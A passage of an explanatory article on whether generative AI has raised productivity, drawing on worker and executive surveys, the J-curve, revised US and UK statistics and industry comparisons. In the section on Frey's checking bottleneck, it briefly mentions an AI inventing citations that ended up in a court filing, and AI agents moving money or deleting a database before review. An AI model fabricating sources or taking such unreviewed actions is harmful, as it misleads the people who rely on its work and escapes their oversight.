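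It also reports what people did with the time they saved. About 85 percent of users said they spent it on other tasks and fewer than 10 percent on breaks or leisure, though people may be reluctant to admit to taking breaks in a survey about work. About 30 percent spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up. AI also created new work. In workplaces with active chatbot programs, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks. Across all workplaces, 35 percent of new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the organization. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, which takes time but doesn't increase how much a school teaches. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI.

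Productivity statistics do not count time saved at home. A study led by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research used browsing data from 200,000 American households and found that AI made online chores such as travel planning at least 76 percent more efficient. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people spent the time they gained with friends or watching television. This extra leisure made them better off but did not raise GDP.

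### What executives report

Executives see a firm's output as well as its hours, and most report no effect from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI. The first version, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in February 2026, reported that over 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. The March revision put the share at nine in ten.

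The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. The 1.5 hours covers only their own use, though commentators sometimes cite it as a measure of how little firms use AI. An executive would also struggle to notice gains as small as those workers report. If workers saved 2 percent of their hours, but part of the saving was hidden from management and part was spent on checking, an executive could easily and honestly report "no effect".

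The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, increase output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. The productivity forecast works out to nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's, although those two estimates are for TFP.

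A separate American survey found larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the productivity gain implied by the executives' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. It was only about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

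Baslandze and colleagues say the two surveys broadly agree, but the implied gains agree more closely than the reported ones. If only one firm in ten had seen any effect, those firms would need an average gain of 18 percent to produce a mean of 1.8 percent. The surveys differ in their countries, samples and questions, and nothing published so far shows which difference matters most.

The gap within the American survey has several possible causes. Baslandze and colleagues think that extra revenue arrives late and that revenue does not yet reflect better quality. The executives may also have overestimated what AI did for them. In an interview for *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, suggested another cause. When anyone can easily produce marketing copy, its price falls, and a firm can produce far more of it without earning more.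 This would hold down revenue per worker, but it would hide the gain from national statistics only if price indexes missed the fall in price.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute the early dip in the productivity J-curve to intangible investment, which is spending that builds future capacity through training, redesigned work, data and software. Official statistics count the workers who do this as an input but omit much of what they create, so they understate productivity until the investment pays off.

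A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each make 10 units a week. The firm adopts an AI tool that immediately makes them 5 percent faster, and it takes 10 people off production to redesign the work around the tool.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units per production worker | 10 | 10.5 | 12 |
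| Total units | 1,000 | 945 | 1,200 |
| Measured units per employee | 10 | 9.45 | 12 |

During the redesign, measured productivity falls by 5.5 percent, although everyone in production is working faster. If statisticians valued the redesign at the 105 units those ten people could have made instead, productivity would have risen by 5 percent, to 10.5. When the redesign ends, the error reverses, and measured productivity jumps by 27 percent, compared with 14 percent if the statistics had counted the investment all along.

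To hide a 1 percent gain across the economy, firms would have to divert roughly 1 percent of all working time to investment that the statistics miss.

Firm-level evidence shows the investment more clearly than the dip in productivity. Among Danish employers that encouraged chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 61 percent had bought a business version and 39 percent offered training. They took this as a sign that some organizations might be at the bottom of a J-curve, but they had no output data to check whether productivity had fallen. Firms in the American survey, especially small ones, spent mostly on running costs such as software subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues found that the implied productivity gains were already positive in 2025, so the average firm was not in a dip by that measure, though the gains might still have been larger without the cost of reorganizing.

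If a theory predicts that productivity gains will come late but doesn't say when, any absence of gains can be explained as delay. Ozkan and two colleagues at the St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors, for remarks on AI and productivity. Lichtenberg reports that about 95 percent of the remarks concerned gains that executives expected in the future, and that this share has held steady since 2023. If firms were moving up the curve, it should have started to fall. One of the researchers, Aakash Kalyani, said that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread and that nobody knows in advance what would prove that the gains had arrived. He may be right about the history, but this makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

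Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the American economy was already moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected their implied productivity gains roughly to double in 2026, and those in the four-country survey expected a 1.4 percent gain by about the end of 2028. Researchers can check both survey forecasts against firms' own accounts within a few years.

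## The national figures and the dispute over a new paradox

Commentators first asked why AI was missing from the productivity statistics. American productivity has since grown faster than it did in the 2010s, and the debate is now about whether AI contributed much to the increase.

### The debate in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, *The Economist* concluded that AI had so far had almost no economic impact. In a Goldman Sachs report published the month before, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, the bank's head of global equity research, Jim Covello, argued that AI would not solve problems complex enough to justify the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to spend on it. The report also included an interview with Acemoglu, who expected only a small gain over ten years, although Goldman's own economists expected a much larger one.

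*The Economist* was describing the present, while Covello and Acemoglu were predicting that generative AI's effects would be small. If that prediction was right, there was no paradox to explain.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) thought a delay in productivity gains was normal. They compared AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it, but growth returned to its old rate once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo lifted growth for longer because it prompted further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research more productive. They concluded that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that businesses have taken a long time to absorb such technologies. They cited a McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible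 effect on company-wide earnings. They also cautioned that productivity growth had stayed modest while smartphones, cloud computing and earlier forms of machine learning matured.

### Growth since 2019

The table shows annual percentage growth in American nonfarm business. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March, and the averages from its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published two weeks later.

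| | Output per hour | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–19 average | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 2020 (implied) | about 5.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 2022 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 2019–25 average | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The 2020 figure is inferred from the six-year average and the figures for the other five years. Much of that year's jump came from businesses laying off less-skilled workers first in the pandemic, which raised average output per hour. The effect reversed when they hired again.

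The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* gives growth of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 but only 1.4 percent since early 2021. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* starts at the beginning of 2023, after the slump, and gives 2.7 percent up to the third quarter of 2025. The end of 2019 is the fairest starting point because the effects of the layoffs and the rehiring then largely cancel out. Measured from there, growth has been 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in 2007–19.

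TFP accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement. It grew by 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6 percent in 2007–19. But TFP growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, which explains most of the fall in labor productivity growth that year. The 2025 figure is preliminary, and the bureau calculated it from six broad types of capital instead of the usual 90.

Output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annualized rate assumes the quarter's pace continues for a year, so the actual rise in those three months was about 0.9 percent. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter.

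### How revisions changed the picture

Because annualizing multiplies a quarter's change by about four, it also multiplies errors. If statisticians misjudge output or hours by a quarter of a percent, the headline moves by a full point. Recent estimates have moved by up to that much (annualized growth in output per hour, percent):

| | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
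| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.6 | – |

The later figure for the end of 2025 appears in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the bureau's release and gives growth for all of 2025 as 2.1 percent instead of 2.2. Quartz (2026) reported the cut to the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure was still 1.4 percent in September, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps By 1.4% In Q2, Unrevised From Preliminary Estimate* (2026). The higher figure comes from a brief market item, 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), and is less certain.

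People who looked for AI in the data during 2025 had lower growth figures than these. As late as January 2026, Batten reported productivity growth of 1.5 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2025 and 1.9 percent over the year to the third, barely above the old average. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics matched its figures to a fuller count of jobs and lowered its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 onward. Because it left output unchanged through the third quarter of 2025, the lower hours raised productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8 to 3.0 percent.

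Britain's revision was much larger. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles explain in *Q3 2026* that the Office for National Statistics adopted a new way of estimating hours worked in November 2026. The new method puts British output per hour 8.8 percent above its 2019 level, while the old one, based on a household survey, gives 3.4 percent. These figures imply annual growth of about 1.2 percent and 0.5 percent, respectively.

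Even on the new method, Britain has grown more slowly than the United States since 2019, although its workers can use the same AI tools. The comparison is rough because the British figures cover the whole economy and the American figures cover only business. Britain's growth did pick up to 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles note that the *Financial Times* has suggested AI as a partial explanation.

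### Two readings in one week

Two prominent economists drew opposite conclusions about the American economy in February 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the call-center study, thought the gains were now visible. A new jobs report had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter economic growth at an annual rate of 3.7 percent. If output had grown that fast with so few extra workers, each hour of work must have produced more. He calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve.

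Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He wrote that a J-curve might explain this, but that it also might not.

Official figures soon weakened Brynjolfsson's case without overturning it. Productivity growth for 2025 was first estimated at 2.2 percent and then at 2.1, partly because fourth-quarter output had grown much more slowly than forecasters expected. But the revised gain from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent, close to his estimate. Brynjolfsson had said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less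 than his figure but faster than in the 2010s.

His calculation would also give the same result for any cause of higher productivity. To link the gain to AI, he pointed to a small group of "power users" who had automated whole workflows and finished in hours what used to take weeks. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics offered the broader evidence that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. Brown thought that earlier job cuts had reversed overhiring during the pandemic, but that cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. But these industries also build and sell AI, so their output would rise with demand for it even if AI made none of their own staff more productive.

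### Did AI cause the pickup?

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflected factors that predated generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Economists have suggested other causes for the pickup, including the wave of job changes and new businesses that followed the pandemic.

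Investment data up to 2024 support the same conclusion. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats this investment as a proxy for AI adoption. But in the bureau's breakdown, packaged software added a steady 0.4 or 0.5 points a year to capital growth throughout, with no jump after ChatGPT. The contribution of computers and similar equipment fell from 0.5 points in 2019 to 0.3 in 2024. The largest data center spending came after 2024.

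AI could still account for part of the pickup. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that it has added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Growth above the 2007–19 average adds up to roughly 4 points over the same period, so by his estimate AI accounts for about an eighth of the pickup. American workers' reports of time saved imply a larger gain of about 1.8 percent by mid-2026. Even if every saved hour had produced extra output, more than half of the pickup would still have other causes.

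#### Comparing industries

If AI were responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Highfill and Samuels (2026) tested this at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates GDP, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, using difference-in-differences on 61 private industries. The AI-intensive group consisted of the sectors where the largest share of companies used AI in 2022, such as information and professional services. After 2021, this group's lead over other industries in annual TFP growth widened by about 2 percentage points, and its lead in annual labor productivity growth widened by 1.3 points.

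This is the most favorable official evidence for AI, but it is fragile. When Highfill and Samuels defined the group by AI use in 2018, the TFP estimate fell to 0.9 points and neither result was statistically significant. Their "after" period covers only 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November 2022. Adoption was also low, as a sector could qualify as AI-intensive if just over 7 percent of its companies used AI.

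Their averages also show where the gap came from (percent a year, each industry counting equally):

| | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Other, to 2021 | Other, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| TFP | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Output per hour in AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. The gap between them and other industries widened because output per hour stopped growing in the others, and AI is unlikely to be the reason. The result for total factor productivity (TFP) is stronger because AI-intensive industries did improve on that measure, but a slowdown in other industries also contributed to it.

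In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared productivity over a longer period in three groups of industries, sorted by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady. Soto, Thieu and Allen suggest watching for a widening gap between the groups as early evidence of an effect from AI, provided that the industries were not already on different paths.

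In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker also found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Companies that quantified their gains in specific tasks reported a median of around 30 percent, mainly in customer support and software development. Only 10 percent of S&P 500 companies quantified the gains from any use of AI, and 1 percent quantified its effect on earnings. Companies with impressive results have more reason to publish them, so the 30 percent figure probably overstates what a typical adopter achieves.

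#### Working harder or working better

Productivity can also rise because businesses use their existing workers and machines more intensively. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour with the same cooks and kitchen, but it has not become better at cooking. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a utilization-adjusted productivity series that removes this effect. No one observes effort directly, so the bank infers it mainly from changes in hours per worker.

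In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites this series to argue that there has been no boom. He contrasts headline growth of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025 with adjusted growth of just 0.2 percent over the year. He describes both figures as labor productivity, but the San Francisco Fed adjusts TFP, so a fairer comparison is with official TFP growth of 0.8 percent in 2025. On that comparison, the adjustment removes about 0.6 points, which is still most of the year's TFP growth.

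The job market makes this explanation plausible. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes strong productivity to solid output and slow growth in hours, since hiring has been weak. Businesses that face rising demand but are reluctant to hire may simply be getting more out of their existing staff. They could also be hiring less because AI does some of the work, and the national totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

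Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, goes further than Frey. In the article by 冯, he says that labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from higher TFP, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. The official figures contradict his claim about 2024. TFP supplied half of the growth in output per hour that year and a little over a third in 2025. Mihov was speaking in July, when the latest quarterly figure was the very weak 0.3 percent, and labor productivity has grown much faster since.

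In the same article, Furman expects AI to help raise labor productivity growth from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. He thinks most firms have yet to use AI on any scale, some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10 percent have already made large gains. On this view, the national average does not show the successes or the temporary losses at individual firms.

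### Frey's checking bottleneck

Frey also has a reason to expect the gains to stay modest. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could generally rely on the result. A spreadsheet might contain a bad input, but it did not invent arithmetic. Generative AI produces text and code that can be wrong while looking right, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

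net time saved = time saved producing a draft − time spent checking it

Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a memo, and AI cuts the drafting to 10. If checking takes 20 minutes, the lawyer saves half an hour. If checking every citation takes 55 minutes, the memo takes five minutes longer than it would without AI. Skipping the check can let errors through. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found them.

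Frey expects large gains where mistakes do little harm and output is easy to test, and small ones in fields such as medicine, law and regulated finance. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and so train fewer people who can check the work later. Mistakes by AI agents are riskier because an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone reviews its work.

The argument fits the contrast between the call center, where agents could judge a suggested reply quickly, and METR's first trial, where developers spent much of their time reviewing code. But the time needed for checking can change. METR's later trial suggested a speedup for returning developers, though the estimate was uncertain, and automated tests can replace some of the review. Frey's bottleneck matters most for work that researchers have not yet measured. The 15 percent gain in the call center already accounts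 for the time agents spent reading suggestions, so forecasters who subtract that time from the figure would count it twice.

### How this differs from Solow's puzzle

Productivity growth had fallen as computers spread when Solow wrote in 1987, but it has been faster than before as AI has spread. The third premise of the new paradox, that national figures show no gain, is therefore hard to maintain in its original form, although economists cannot tell how much of the gain came from AI.

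Enthusiasts for computers had to explain why a useful technology had not prevented the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. Productivity growth has recently picked up, so enthusiasts for AI instead have to show that the pickup would have been smaller without AI. The pickup alone does not prove that AI is responsible for it, just as the earlier slowdown did not prove that computers were useless.

Better statistics helped settle the argument over the original Solow paradox. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years between Solow's remark and a consensus on what information technology had contributed. In that time, the BEA changed how it measured growth in output and began to count software as investment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics improved its price indexes for technology. The national accounts still have no separate line for AI. The questions in the surveys that Highfill and Samuels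 relied on changed from year to year, and in 2022 a quarter of companies did not know whether they used AI.
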